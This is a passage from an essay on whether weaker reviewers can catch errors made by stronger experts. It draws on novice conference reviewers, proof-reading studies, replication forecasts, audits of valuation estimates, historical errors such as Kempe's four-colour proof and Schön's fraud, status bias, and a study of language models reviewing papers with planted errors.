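Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested even less experienced reviewers in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*. They recruited master's students, junior doctoral students and recent graduates, nearly all from five large American universities, and asked each to review one unpublished paper. Of the 134 who did so, 52 wrote reviews good enough to earn an invitation to review for ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference. Only 12% of the 52 would have met the conference's ordinary requirements for volunteers.

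Senior members of the programme committee, who didn't know which reviewers were novices, rated the reviews from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations). The novices' reviews averaged 2.26 and the other reviewers' averaged 2.08. The novices' reviews were also about two-thirds longer. The novices reported slightly less expertise than the other reviewers but were just as confident in their reviews.

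This does not show that novices are better reviewers. These were the best 52 of 134, and each reviewed three papers, compared with an average of 5.4 for everyone else. Their papers matched their interests more closely. They also had a mentor, who, for instance, asked them to fix the many first drafts that discussed the authors instead of the paper. Stelmakh and colleagues acknowledge that the raters, who were given no definition of quality, may have rewarded length itself. First-time reviewers may also try harder. At NeurIPS in the same year, people reviewing for their first big conference got better ratings than those who had done it before.

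The regular ICML reviewers provide a comparison without the selection and mentoring. Experienced researchers invited by the organisers averaged 2.11, and volunteers, most of them early in their careers, averaged 2.02. The senior group scored slightly better this time, but the organisers had invited some of its members because they had reviewed well before.

A trial review therefore seems to be a better guide to a reviewer's ability than a list of qualifications. But this doesn't settle how novices cope with a large gap in expertise, because three-quarters of the 52 had already published something and doctoral students write many of the papers at such conferences. Several authors in the trial round mentioned that reviewers had found errors in their papers, but Stelmakh and colleagues did not count errors in either round. They suggest that conferences could ask junior reviewers to check technical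 details such as proofs and leave judgements of importance to senior ones, though whether that is wise depends on how well beginners can check a proof.

### Students and mathematicians reading proofs

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Annie and John Selden gave eight undergraduates four short arguments written by other students. Each argument was supposed to prove that if the square of a whole number is a multiple of 3, then so is the number itself. Only one did. Another proved the converse, that if a number is a multiple of 3, then so is its square. The converse is easy to prove, since the square of 3k is 9k², a multiple of 3. Every line of such an argument can be correct, so a reader who checks only the individual lines may miss that it proves the wrong statement.

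At first the undergraduates judged 46% of the arguments correctly, slightly worse than a coin toss. By the end of the interviews, in which the Seldens had them reread and reconsider the arguments, they judged 81% correctly. Nobody had taught them anything in between, so they must have had much of the knowledge they needed from the start and not used it. The improvement is less impressive given that three of the four arguments were faulty, so rejecting all of them unread would have scored 75%. The students also noticed local slips more readily than faults in the overall structure, such as proving the wrong statement.

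Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, used eye-tracking to compare beginning undergraduates with research mathematicians. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on the surface features of an argument. The mathematicians more often looked back and forth between consecutive lines, apparently to work out why the second followed from the first. Proofs usually leave such reasons unstated, so a reader who doesn't look for them can't notice when a line doesn't follow.

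This is better evidence than the studies of seniority that a large gap in expertise reduces detection. It suggests that beginners miss errors partly because they know less mathematics and partly because they examine the wrong parts of the text. However, both experiments were small and used elementary arguments. Inglis and Alcock also found that the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid, so the experts' judgments were not a perfect standard for assessing the beginners' answers.

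### Lay people predicting which studies will replicate

Psychologists have tested lay people on a question with a clearer answer, whether a published finding will replicate (hold up when the study is repeated). In several large projects, between about a third and two-thirds of findings replicated. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to judge 27 well-known findings. Their predictions were 59% accurate, better than chance, and accuracy rose to 67% when participants were also told how strong the original evidence was.

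Experts do not appear to do much better. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, cite four projects in which researchers from the relevant fields predicted whether studies would replicate. On average the researchers were right 66% of the time in surveys and 73% when they traded bets on the outcomes. The experts and the lay people judged different collections of studies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

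However, experts had helped the lay people by writing short, plain descriptions of the studies and putting the strength of the evidence into words. Wang and colleagues left out this help and showed 405 Mechanical Turk workers the title, the abstract and the description of an experiment from published psychology papers. For each of 89 papers, about 50 workers estimated the chance that the finding would replicate.

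The workers took the job seriously. In 92% of the responses they correctly reported how many participants the experiment had, and in two-thirds they said they understood the main claim clearly or at least in general terms. Yet their average estimate of the chance of replication was above 50% for all 89 papers, including the 53 whose findings had failed to replicate. If we treat an average below 50% as an objection, the group's detection rate was zero.

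They were too optimistic, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that they had more faith in the sounder papers. The correlation between the order of their estimates and the actual outcomes was −0.18, which is not significantly different from zero and, if anything, in the wrong direction.

The Mechanical Turk workers may have failed because they lacked access to the evidence, because they could not have interpreted it, or both. Wang and colleagues had left out the results sections because they were long and full of statistics, and Hoogeveen's participants improved from 59% to 67% when they received a summary of this kind of information. The workers' failure therefore does not show that lay people can check research only when an expert has explained it to them. Separating lack of access from inability to interpret the evidence would require giving the full papers to both lay people and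 experts.

Predicting that a result won't replicate is different from identifying the mistake in it. Hoogeveen and colleagues were interested in whether findings that seem intuitively plausible are more likely to hold up. Someone can doubt a result because it seems implausible, as physicists did when they dismissed Lord Rayleigh's claim about hydrogen atoms, without knowing what went wrong. Lay people can judge whether a psychology finding is plausible because they have a lifetime's experience of how people behave. They have no comparable experience of proteins or quantum fields, so their success with social science probably overstates what they could do in fields where the capability gap is wider.

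None of these experiments widens the capability gap between reviewer and expert in measured steps while keeping the task the same. Researchers can do this with AI models of different strengths.

### How auditors check a specialist's estimate

Many figures in a company's accounts are estimates. The *fair value* of an asset, for example, is roughly the price it would fetch in an orderly sale on the date of the accounts. An auditor can look up the price of a listed share, but a private business or an unusual loan has no published price, so the company's managers, or a valuation specialist working for them, must estimate its fair value with a model.

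A simple model values a business by the cash it will produce. If the business will bring in C dollars next year, and that amount will grow at a rate g every year after, then its value today is

V = C / (r − g),

where r is the discount rate, the yearly return that a buyer would demand for bearing the risk. Suppose that C is $10 million and that the company's specialist chooses a discount rate of 9% and growth of 3%. The business is then worth 10 / 0.06, or about $167 million.

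Auditing standards generally give auditors three ways to test such a figure, as the accounting firm KPM explains in *How Accounting Estimates are Audited*. They can test the managers' own process by checking the data, assumptions and arithmetic. They can produce an independent estimate and compare the two. Or they can look at what happened after the date of the accounts, since a sale of the business two months later would be good evidence of its value.

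The first method can fail even if the auditor performs every step properly. Suppose the auditor considers any discount rate from 9% to 11% reasonable, and any growth rate from 1% to 3%. The auditor would then accept the specialist's assumptions of 9% and 3%, and would find no error in the arithmetic. But both assumptions are at the end of the range that makes the business look more valuable. With the middle values, 10% and 2%, the business is worth $125 million, so the company's figure is a third higher. An auditor who had made an independent estimate would probably have noticed the difference.

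Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they work. The auditors overwhelmingly chose to verify the managers' estimate piece by piece, and seldom analysed critically whether the whole made sense. The problems they described included failing to notice when an estimate conflicted with the company's other internal data or with conditions outside it. For example, an auditor might accept a valuation that assumes 3% growth after seeing a sales budget that predicts a decline.

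PCAOB staff have warned that auditors may anchor on the managers' estimate. A figure of $160 million is likely to seem more natural to someone who has already seen $167 million than to someone who has seen no estimate.

Audit firms employ their own valuation specialists, but Griffith and colleagues identified the resulting division of knowledge as one of two root causes of the problems in these audits. Auditors relied too heavily on the specialists to find and challenge the critical assumptions. The specialist understands the model and the auditor knows the rest of the company's books, so both may miss a conflict between the model and the books. Even within one audit, the overlap in expertise that Polanyi's chain depends on is weak.

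The other root cause was that auditing standards and the firms' own policies emphasise verifying the managers' model. Griffith and colleagues argue that firms took procedures that suit accounts with little uncertainty and applied them to estimates, where they probably work less well. The way regulators inspect audits reinforced this practice. If this is right, lack of expertise is only part of the problem, and auditors might do better by using their existing knowledge differently.

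An experiment supports that reading. In *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015) tested an intervention meant to make auditors think more critically. Auditors who received it were better at recognising unreasonable estimates because they picked up contradictory information from different parts of the audit. Further analysis indicated that they were thinking differently, not just working harder. Similarly, the Seldens' students judged better the second time without learning any new mathematics.

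### What an audit deficiency shows

We can't learn from interviews how often auditors fail. The PCAOB publishes figures that appear to show this, because its inspectors re-examine parts of several hundred audits each year. The usual figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) reports that inspectors looked at 780 audits in 2025 and found such deficiencies in 23% of them, down from 38% the year before.

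| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The "Big Four" US firms | 20% | 8% |
| All six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms that audit more than 100 companies | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms that audit 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) defines a Part I.A deficiency as one so significant that, in the inspectors' view, the firm had not obtained enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion when it signed the audit report. Such a deficiency doesn't show that the accounts contained an error, or that the auditor missed one.

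Companies rarely restate accounts whose audits have been reviewed. A restatement corrects a material error in figures a company has already published. Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by a body that represents the audit profession, reports one restatement among 312 audits reviewed in 2025, apparently those of the six largest US audit firms. The low number is somewhat reassuring, but a company can correct an error only after somebody discovers it. An optimistic valuation of a private business may never be discovered, especially if the business later does well.

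The deficiency rate also doesn't measure how often audits fail in general. Inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they look risky, and they concentrate on the complicated parts. PCAOB staff state that an inspection isn't designed to find every deficiency, even in the audits inspectors select. The figures cover all kinds of audit work, so they don't isolate specialists' estimates.

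The table shows that small American firms had four times the deficiency rate of the Big Four in 2025, but this doesn't establish that less capable auditors detect less. Small firms presumably have fewer valuation specialists to call on. But they also have different clients, with different accounts and record-keeping, and the inspectors did not give large and small firms the same accounts to check. A difference in resources or diligence would also produce this pattern, even if the auditors were equally able.

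Nobody knows what share of audit deficiencies inspectors detect. If they missed more deficiencies, or if their superiors removed more of their findings, the published deficiency rate would fall just as it would if auditors had improved. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests that something like this may have happened. The Big Four's earlier progress pointed to a rate of between 14% and 17% for 2025, but the PCAOB reported 8%. The article estimates a one in 14,000 chance that luck alone produced the fall from 20% to 8%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The article acknowledges that its suspicion is speculative, because the law keeps the inspection process confidential.

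Regulators elsewhere saw no such improvement. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* cites an international association of audit regulators, which reported that findings at the large networks rose by one percent in 2025. American auditors may have improved while auditors abroad did not, or American inspectors may have become less strict, but these explanations can't be told apart from the published rates alone.

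## Errors in mathematics and science that lasted for years

Experimenters who plant errors know which ones the reviewers missed. In ordinary research, a missed error stays unknown until somebody finds it, which may take decades. Some of the errors in the best-documented cases escaped readers who were at least as capable as the author, which suggests that errors survive not only because the author is more capable than the readers.

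### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, published a proof in 1879. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, Arthur Cayley, a leading mathematician who had taught Kempe, suggested where to submit it, and another mathematician read it before publication and simplified parts of it. Kempe later published two improved versions. The proof stood for 11 years, until Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham in his twenties, refuted it in 1890. Dirac's *Percy John Heawood* lists the refutation as Heawood's first paper.

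Kempe showed that every map contains a country with five or fewer neighbours. He removed that country, coloured the smaller map with four colours, and then put the country back. If its neighbours used at most three colours, it could take the fourth. Otherwise, Kempe recoloured part of the map to free a colour.

A red country and all the countries you can reach from it by crossing only red and green ones form what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain never gives two neighboring countries the same color, because no country bordering the chain is red or green.

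The proof is correct for the case where X has four neighbours, A, B, C and D in order around it, coloured red, blue, green and yellow. If A and C are in different red-green chains, swapping the colours in A's chain makes A green and frees red for X. If they are in the same chain, that chain and X form a ring that separates B from D. B and D must then be in different blue-yellow chains, so swapping the colours in B's chain makes B yellow and frees blue for X.

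The proof fails when X has five neighbours. Suppose that a red-yellow chain connects A to C and a red-green chain connects A to D. Kempe made two swaps, one of blue and green in the chain containing B and one of blue and yellow in the chain containing E:

| Neighbour of X, in order | Before | After both swaps |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | red |
| B | blue | green |
| C | yellow | yellow |
| D | green | green |
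| E | blue | yellow |

Blue now appears to be free for X. Either swap is valid alone, but doing both can fail. The red-yellow and red-green chains may cross, since both contain red countries, and B's chain may then touch E's chain. If a green country in B's chain borders a yellow country in E's chain, the two swaps turn both countries blue, so two neighbours have the same colour. Heawood drew a map on which this happens.

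In *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, Sipka points to two features of Kempe's paper that may explain why nobody noticed its error. Most of the 16 diagrams only illustrate definitions, and none applies the method to a complicated map. The argument is also almost entirely in prose, which makes it hard to check. A reader who tried the method on a few small maps would have found that it worked.

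A capability gap is a poor explanation for why this error lasted. Cayley was at least as capable a mathematician as Kempe, and Peter Guthrie Tait, a professor at Edinburgh, studied the problem closely enough to publish two papers on it. In 1896 the Belgian mathematician Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin also found the error, apparently without having heard of Heawood's paper. If two people found it independently, other readers probably could have too, had they looked at that step with suspicion.

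### A knot that appeared twice

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop, and two knots are the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting it. Knot tables sort knots by the smallest number of crossings needed to draw them. In 1900 Charles Little published a table that listed two drawings of the same ten-crossing knot as different knots. John Conway, an exceptionally inventive mathematician, missed the duplicate when compiling a table published in 1970. Kenneth Perko noticed it in 1973.

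Perko had studied with leading knot theorists at Princeton before becoming a lawyer, and he found the duplicate by drawing diagrams on a legal pad. Elwes (2013) gives this account in *The revenge of the Perko pair*, after hearing from Perko, to correct the common story that he was an amateur who worked with rope on the living-room floor. The case therefore shows that a well-trained person outside the profession can find something that a more eminent expert missed, but not that an untrained outsider can.

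It is much easier to confirm that two drawings show the same knot than that they show different ones. Perko could prove that his two drawings showed the same knot with a sequence of diagrams leading from one to the other, as KnotPlot's *Perko pair knots* describes. The sequence is a certificate, because a reader can check each small change. Proving that two knots are different requires finding a property that stays the same however a knot is deformed, and showing that the two knots differ in it.

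Little thought the *writhe* was one such property. It is the sum of the crossings in a drawing of a knot, each counted as +1 or −1 according to how the upper strand passes over the lower one when both are followed in a chosen direction around the knot. Little claimed in 1900 that all drawings of a knot have the same writhe if they contain no crossings that a simple twist would remove. According to Wikipedia's *Perko pair*, Perko's two drawings disprove this claim. They have different writhes, so anybody who trusted Little's theorem would have had good reason to think the drawings showed different knots.

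Every knot in a table of 166 must differ from every other, which makes 166 × 165 / 2 = 13,695 pairs to tell apart. In this case, just one pair was wrong, because both entries were the same knot. Nobody has to compare every pair by hand, because properties like the ones Little was looking for sort the knots into small groups. But a reader who checks a few pairs at random will almost certainly miss the duplicate.

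The mistake stayed in print after it was corrected. In *On the classification of knots*, Perko (1974) printed diagrams of 165 ten-crossing knots. Two years later, a standard table by Dale Rolfsen still listed 166, with the duplicates as numbers 161 and 162 (Knot Atlas, *10 161 Further Notes and Views*). Some later tables deleted number 162 and lowered each later knot's number by one. People who looked up 161 and 162 in those tables found two different knots and printed them as the identical pair. This error appeared on the reference site MathWorld and in a popular book by Elwes.

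Perko pointed out this new mistake too, and explained in a comment on Elwes's article how a non-specialist could detect it. The wrongly included knot has a writhe of 3, ignoring the sign, whereas any ten-crossing drawing of Perko's knot has a writhe between 8 and 10. Counting the writhe takes a few minutes, but people copying a well-known picture had no particular reason to check.

### Identical noise in Schön's graphs

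Starting in 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs, Lucent's research arm, published a series of spectacular results. He and his colleagues reported turning organic materials into superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. No other group could reproduce the results. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes growing frustration among researchers who wondered whether the technique was just extremely hard to master.

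An apparent capability gap protected Schön. When a physicist seems unusually skilled, other people's failures to repeat the experiment look like evidence that they lack skill. Schön's managers had also heard about problems with the work in the autumn of 2001, but attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping.

The breakthrough came from comparing graphs. In the spring of 2002, researchers at Bell Labs told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, that two of Schön's papers contained very similar curves for slightly different materials. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that parts of the curves matched "down to each supposedly random wiggle". Paul McEuen of Cornell then found the same noise in a third paper, published in 2000, on yet another material. Random noise should differ between measurements, even on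 the same device.

A reader could notice this without knowing whether an organic crystal could become a superconductor, but only by comparing several papers. A referee normally judges one paper at a time.

*Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) gives the findings of the outside-led committee that Bell Labs appointed to investigate Schön's work. Schön had deleted almost all the raw data and no working devices remained, but the committee recovered numbers from the graphs in electronic drafts. In one graph, two curves were supposed to come from different measurements, but one was the other multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point. A reader would have struggled to see this on the printed page. Another set of results was so precise that it would have required about 5,000 measurements. The committee found misconduct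 in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined.

McEuen, who had helped expose the copied curves, was shocked to learn that other data had been invented. Finding one error gave investigators a reason to look for others that no reader had suspected. Schön's co-authors had missed these errors too. None of them had witnessed the most important measurements, though the most senior, Bertram Batlogg, had asked for more data and experimental details.

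Donald Levy, who edited a chemical physics journal, told Physics Today that referees should not have been expected to detect the fraud. He thought they have to assume good faith, because a paper is nearly impossible to evaluate once fraud is a possibility. That is a reasonable description of a referee's job, but it means that acceptance by a journal is very weak evidence that the data are genuine.

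### The kinds of error that last

These cases and a few others suggest five kinds of lasting error. The kinds overlap (Kempe's gap could also count as a missing case), but they need different checks.

| Kind of error | Example | Why readers miss it | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap in one step | Kempe's two colour swaps | The step works in simple examples | Trying harder examples |
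| A missing case | The duplicate in Little's knot table | There are too many cases to check casually | A systematic search |
| A false result borrowed from elsewhere | A thesis that relied on a mistaken paper | The new reasoning is sound | Checking the source, or an impossible conclusion |
| Invented data | Schön's graphs | Each paper looks plausible alone | Raw data, or comparison between papers |
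| An assumption that a whole field shares | The luminiferous aether | The readers make the same assumption | A surprising measurement, or a theory that does without it |

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on interviews with 95 people, nearly all of them editors of mathematics journals. One of them remembered a doctoral student presenting a result that couldn't be true. The student had checked all the calculations and they were right, but they depended on a published paper that contained a mistake, so checking them again would not have revealed the problem. The supervisor noticed it by comparing the conclusion with other knowledge, as Polanyi's physicists did with Lord Rayleigh's claim.

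An error is harder to detect when the reviewer shares the assumption behind it. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light needed a medium to travel through, as sound needs air, which they called the luminiferous aether. A referee could have checked every line of a paper on the aether's properties and found nothing wrong, because author and referee both took its existence for granted. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the aether by comparing the travel times of light in different directions. They found almost none of the effect they expected. Hendrik Lorentz and others kept the aether and proposed that objects shrink slightly as they move through it. In 1905 Albert Einstein published the special theory of relativity, which didn't need the aether.

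Extra reviewers with the same training would have done little to expose the assumption that the aether existed, which is an extreme case of correlated misses. Physicists also needed more than one contrary measurement before they abandoned it. The aether differs from the other examples because Einstein showed it was unnecessary, which is not quite the same as finding a false step. Biologists miscounted human chromosomes for decades, which is a plainer example of a factual error that a field shared.

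### How mathematics referees read a proof

Lasting errors ought to be easiest to prevent in mathematics, because a paper normally contains the whole argument and a referee doesn't need a laboratory to check it. Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated that they spent eight to ten hours on an average paper, about twice as long as the reviewers in *Scientific sinkhole*, and some had spent 50 hours or more. But journals usually ask only one referee to check a proof, because the work is slow.

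Referees look for the few difficult steps in an argument and study those closely. They skip steps that seem plausible and seldom read line by line. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because they had thought about the problem before and knew where "the action has to be". Referees also slow down when a result looks too strong for the methods, or when the writing suddenly becomes vague. Greiffenhagen cites the philosopher Line Edslev Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians, who described much the same approach.

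This uses a specialist's time efficiently, and it helps explain which errors remain. Referees have a good chance of noticing an error in a step that everyone expects to be difficult, but the author and the referee may both miss an error in a step that looks routine to them.

Nobody knows how often referees check every line. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) surveyed 27 journal editors and received 13 replies. Of the 11 who said how much a referee should check, six wanted every proof checked in detail and five wanted only some. One of the six added that in practice they were happy if a referee checked some of the proofs in detail. On average, the editors guessed that 52.3% of referees did a good job of checking correctness. The average guess was 61.3% among editors of top journals and 42.5% among editors of middle-ranking ones.

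These figures are a handful of editors' opinions of how well referees work, not counts of the errors referees find. Mathematicians who rely on a published paper also can't tell from it whether a referee checked every line or just found the main idea convincing.

Geist and colleagues found stronger evidence that referees in mathematics judge papers consistently. They measured agreement between pairs of referees on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.78 at a mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 at seven theoretical computer science conferences, compared with an average of 0.13 across two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences. But these referees were recommending whether to accept or reject papers and, like the two NeurIPS committees, they could agree because both had overlooked the same mistake.

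Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. More often, they can't see how one line leads to the next. The author usually fills the gap by adding detail, but occasionally discovers that the argument doesn't work. Sometimes the referee remains unconvinced but can't show that anything is wrong. One editor couldn't find anyone to comment on a paper, then learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not yet found the mistake.

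The review of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem shows how much asking questions can help a reviewer. Nick Katz, one of the referees, worked through the manuscript over a summer and sent Wiles frequent questions. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed it when Wiles explained the proof in a course of lectures. It emerged when Katz had to understand each step and could ask about any that remained unclear. Wiles later repaired the proof with Richard Taylor's help.

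A second referee can find errors the first missed, because referees have different knowledge and habits. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that this is why many mathematicians want several experts to check a proof before they rely on it. Journals usually use a single referee, so most of this extra checking has to happen after publication.

### Errors that nobody has found

According to Greiffenhagen's interviewees, people usually discover published mistakes when they try to use a result or prove it another way. The person who finds the mistake is often the paper's own author. One interviewee had found a serious mistake in their own paper while reading the printer's proofs, after the referee had missed it. Important papers get more of this scrutiny, and a mistake in a paper that nobody uses may remain indefinitely.

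Any list of known errors is a biased sample because it leaves out the errors nobody has found. Greiffenhagen mentions a 1935 book in which Maurice Lecat listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. The book shows that mathematicians had published many errors, but not what share of them had been found. Martin Blume, then editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society's journals, made the same point about fraud after the Schön case. He said the journals very seldom received hints of invented data, "although we don't know what's not being caught".

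Suppose widely used papers contain 100 errors, each with a 20% chance of being found every year, and papers that hardly anyone uses contain another 100, each with a 1% chance. After ten years, people will have found about 89 errors in the first group but only 10 in the second. A historian who studied these 99 known errors would conclude that errors last four years on average, but would not know about the other 101, most of which will last for decades.

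One interviewee told Greiffenhagen that some colleagues think errors in uninteresting papers don't matter, because nobody will read those papers. That may be true while nobody uses the papers, but the doctoral student's experience shows that the errors can matter once somebody does.

The sample is also biased towards errors that are easy to demonstrate. Heawood could show readers a map, Perko a series of drawings, and Sohn and McEuen a set of matching graphs. These cases support the view that an error is often easy to confirm once someone has found it. But we can't use them to estimate how many errors lack such a simple demonstration, because those errors are the most likely to remain undiscovered or disputed.

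A lasting error in a proof also doesn't mean the conclusion is false. Kempe could not repair his proof, but Heawood used part of it to show that five colours are always enough. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, explains that several of Kempe's ideas reappeared when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The author who withdrew a paper at the printing stage was also right about the result, which somebody else proved two years later.

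A flawed proof of a true theorem does less harm than a false theorem, but the error is harder to discover. A false theorem may eventually contradict something else, as the thesis result did. Nobody could have refuted Kempe by finding a map that needed five colours, because no such map exists. People could find his mistake only by examining the proof itself.

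## How deference to status weakens checking

The name on a paper affects how harshly reviewers judge it. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by two members of their own team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so a difference between universities could not affect the result. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and different groups saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The paper had never appeared online, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

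The clearest comparison covers 313 reviewers who agreed to review the paper before seeing any name.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 10% |

The name also changed what reviewers thought of the evidence. About a fifth of those who saw Inoua's name agreed that the data supported the conclusions, compared with about a third of those who saw no name and nearly three-fifths of those who saw Smith's.

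This is strong evidence of status bias, but it measures how lenient reviewers were, not how many errors they missed. Nobody had planted mistakes in the paper or established whether it deserved rejection. Reviewers who saw Smith's name may have noticed the same faults as everyone else and trusted Smith to fix them. In the BMJ experiment with eight added weaknesses, hiding the authors' names made no significant difference to how many weaknesses reviewers found. Huber and colleagues also used only one paper and one pair of authors, and a Nobel laureate is an extreme case of high status.

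An author's university or country seems to influence reviewers much less than a laureate's name does. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes a survey in which 4,147 scientists from six disciplines each rated one abstract. Everyone in a discipline read the same text, but the experimenters varied the author's university and country. Only two of 36 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and in one of the two the scientists favoured the less prestigious university. However, the ratings had no consequences, and few of the scientists invited took part. Experiments in real peer review have given mixed results. At a leading computer science conference, reviewers who could see the authors' names were more likely to accept papers from top universities than those who couldn't, while an experiment at an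 economics journal found no such effect.

### Authority and uncertainty

Even mathematicians can find an argument more persuasive when they know that an eminent mathematician wrote it, although a proof is supposed to stand on its own. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejia-Ramos asked 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates to rate how far three arguments persuaded them, from 0 to 100. For each argument, half of the readers learned who had written it. One was an informal argument about the digits of π by Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Naming him raised the ratings by about 8 points. Naming J. E. Littlewood, a celebrated Cambridge mathematician, as the source of an argument from a picture raised the mathematicians' ratings by 17 points. Naming the source of the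 third argument, a formal proof from a textbook, made no difference.

The textbook may have lacked prestige, or its proof may have been too easy, so Inglis and Mejia-Ramos tested 71 other mathematicians with a harder proof by George Pólya, who was as eminent as Littlewood. Again the name had no effect. In a further experiment, they told 214 mathematicians to consider only the information in the argument, but the names of Gowers and Littlewood still raised the ratings.

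Inglis and Mejia-Ramos concluded that authority matters only when readers remain uncertain after reading an argument. If so, a capability gap should make deference stronger, because a weaker checker has more doubts left after reading, and the author's reputation can settle them. They didn't test this prediction directly, and none of the arguments in their study contained a planted error.

Littlewood's name did not make the undergraduates trust the picture, apparently because many had learned that a picture is never a proof. One wrote that proving something with a graph was "a cardinal sin". The mathematicians were more flexible, so a famous name could sway them. A rigid rule can keep a less expert reader from deferring to authority, but this one also made students reject good visual arguments.

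AI reviewers may not share this weakness. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave two openly available models papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with the authors' names removed, listed with famous universities, or listed with invented obscure ones. One model's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 out of 10, and the other's were just as close together. The models found 12.1% of 145 planted errors overall, and the author's identity made no significant difference to how many they found.

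But status may have made little difference to the models' reviews because almost nothing did. Their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 whether human reviewers had rated the papers 3.4 or 6.8. When every paper scores high and the detection rate is only 12%, a famous name can't raise scores or reduce detection by much. Newer models catch far more errors, so Alharbi's result may not hold for them.

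### Four cases of misplaced trust

People have sometimes deferred more to an accepted result than to a person. In 1921 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter reported in *The Y-chromosome in mammals* that counts of human chromosomes had ranged from 45 to 48, although the clearest cells showed only 46. He later settled on 48, which was the accepted number for some 30 years, according to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute.

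Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, corrected the accepted count of 48. They improved a method of spreading chromosomes in a weak solution so they could count them without overlaps, and found 46 in 261 of 265 dividing cells from four embryos. They then learned that colleagues studying embryonic liver had repeatedly counted 46 the previous spring, but suspended the work because they couldn't find all 48. Tjio and Levan also thought many published photographs fitted 46 better than 48.

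Chromosomes were very hard to count with the older methods. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, guesses before 1923 ranged from 8 to 64. Poor technique therefore explains much of the delay, but not the suspended study. Those researchers had counted correctly and concluded that something was wrong with their slides.

Vladimir Voevodsky, another Fields medallist, experienced this problem as the author whom everyone trusted. From 1993, several groups studied one of his papers in seminars and used it in their own work, but none noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky discovered the mistake in 1999 or 2000 while giving lectures in Princeton, where Pierre Deligne, an equally distinguished mathematician, was taking notes and checking every step. The lemma could not be saved, but Voevodsky proved a weaker one that was enough for every application.

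Voevodsky said the episode scared him, and he didn't think it was an accident. In his view, mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author, the argument is hard to check, and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Each of these is a sensible reason for a busy reader to skip a detailed check, but together they steer readers away from the arguments in which an error is most likely to survive. Voevodsky turned to proofs that a computer can check, because the result doesn't depend on the author's reputation.

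Knowing a colleague's verdict can have the same effect as knowing an author's name. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. An FBI examiner matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had nothing to do with the attack. Two more FBI experts and an independent expert appointed by a court confirmed the match. All three knew that an earlier examiner had declared it. The FBI stood by the match even after the Spanish police disputed it, and arrested Mayfield in May. Two weeks later the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, and Mayfield went free.

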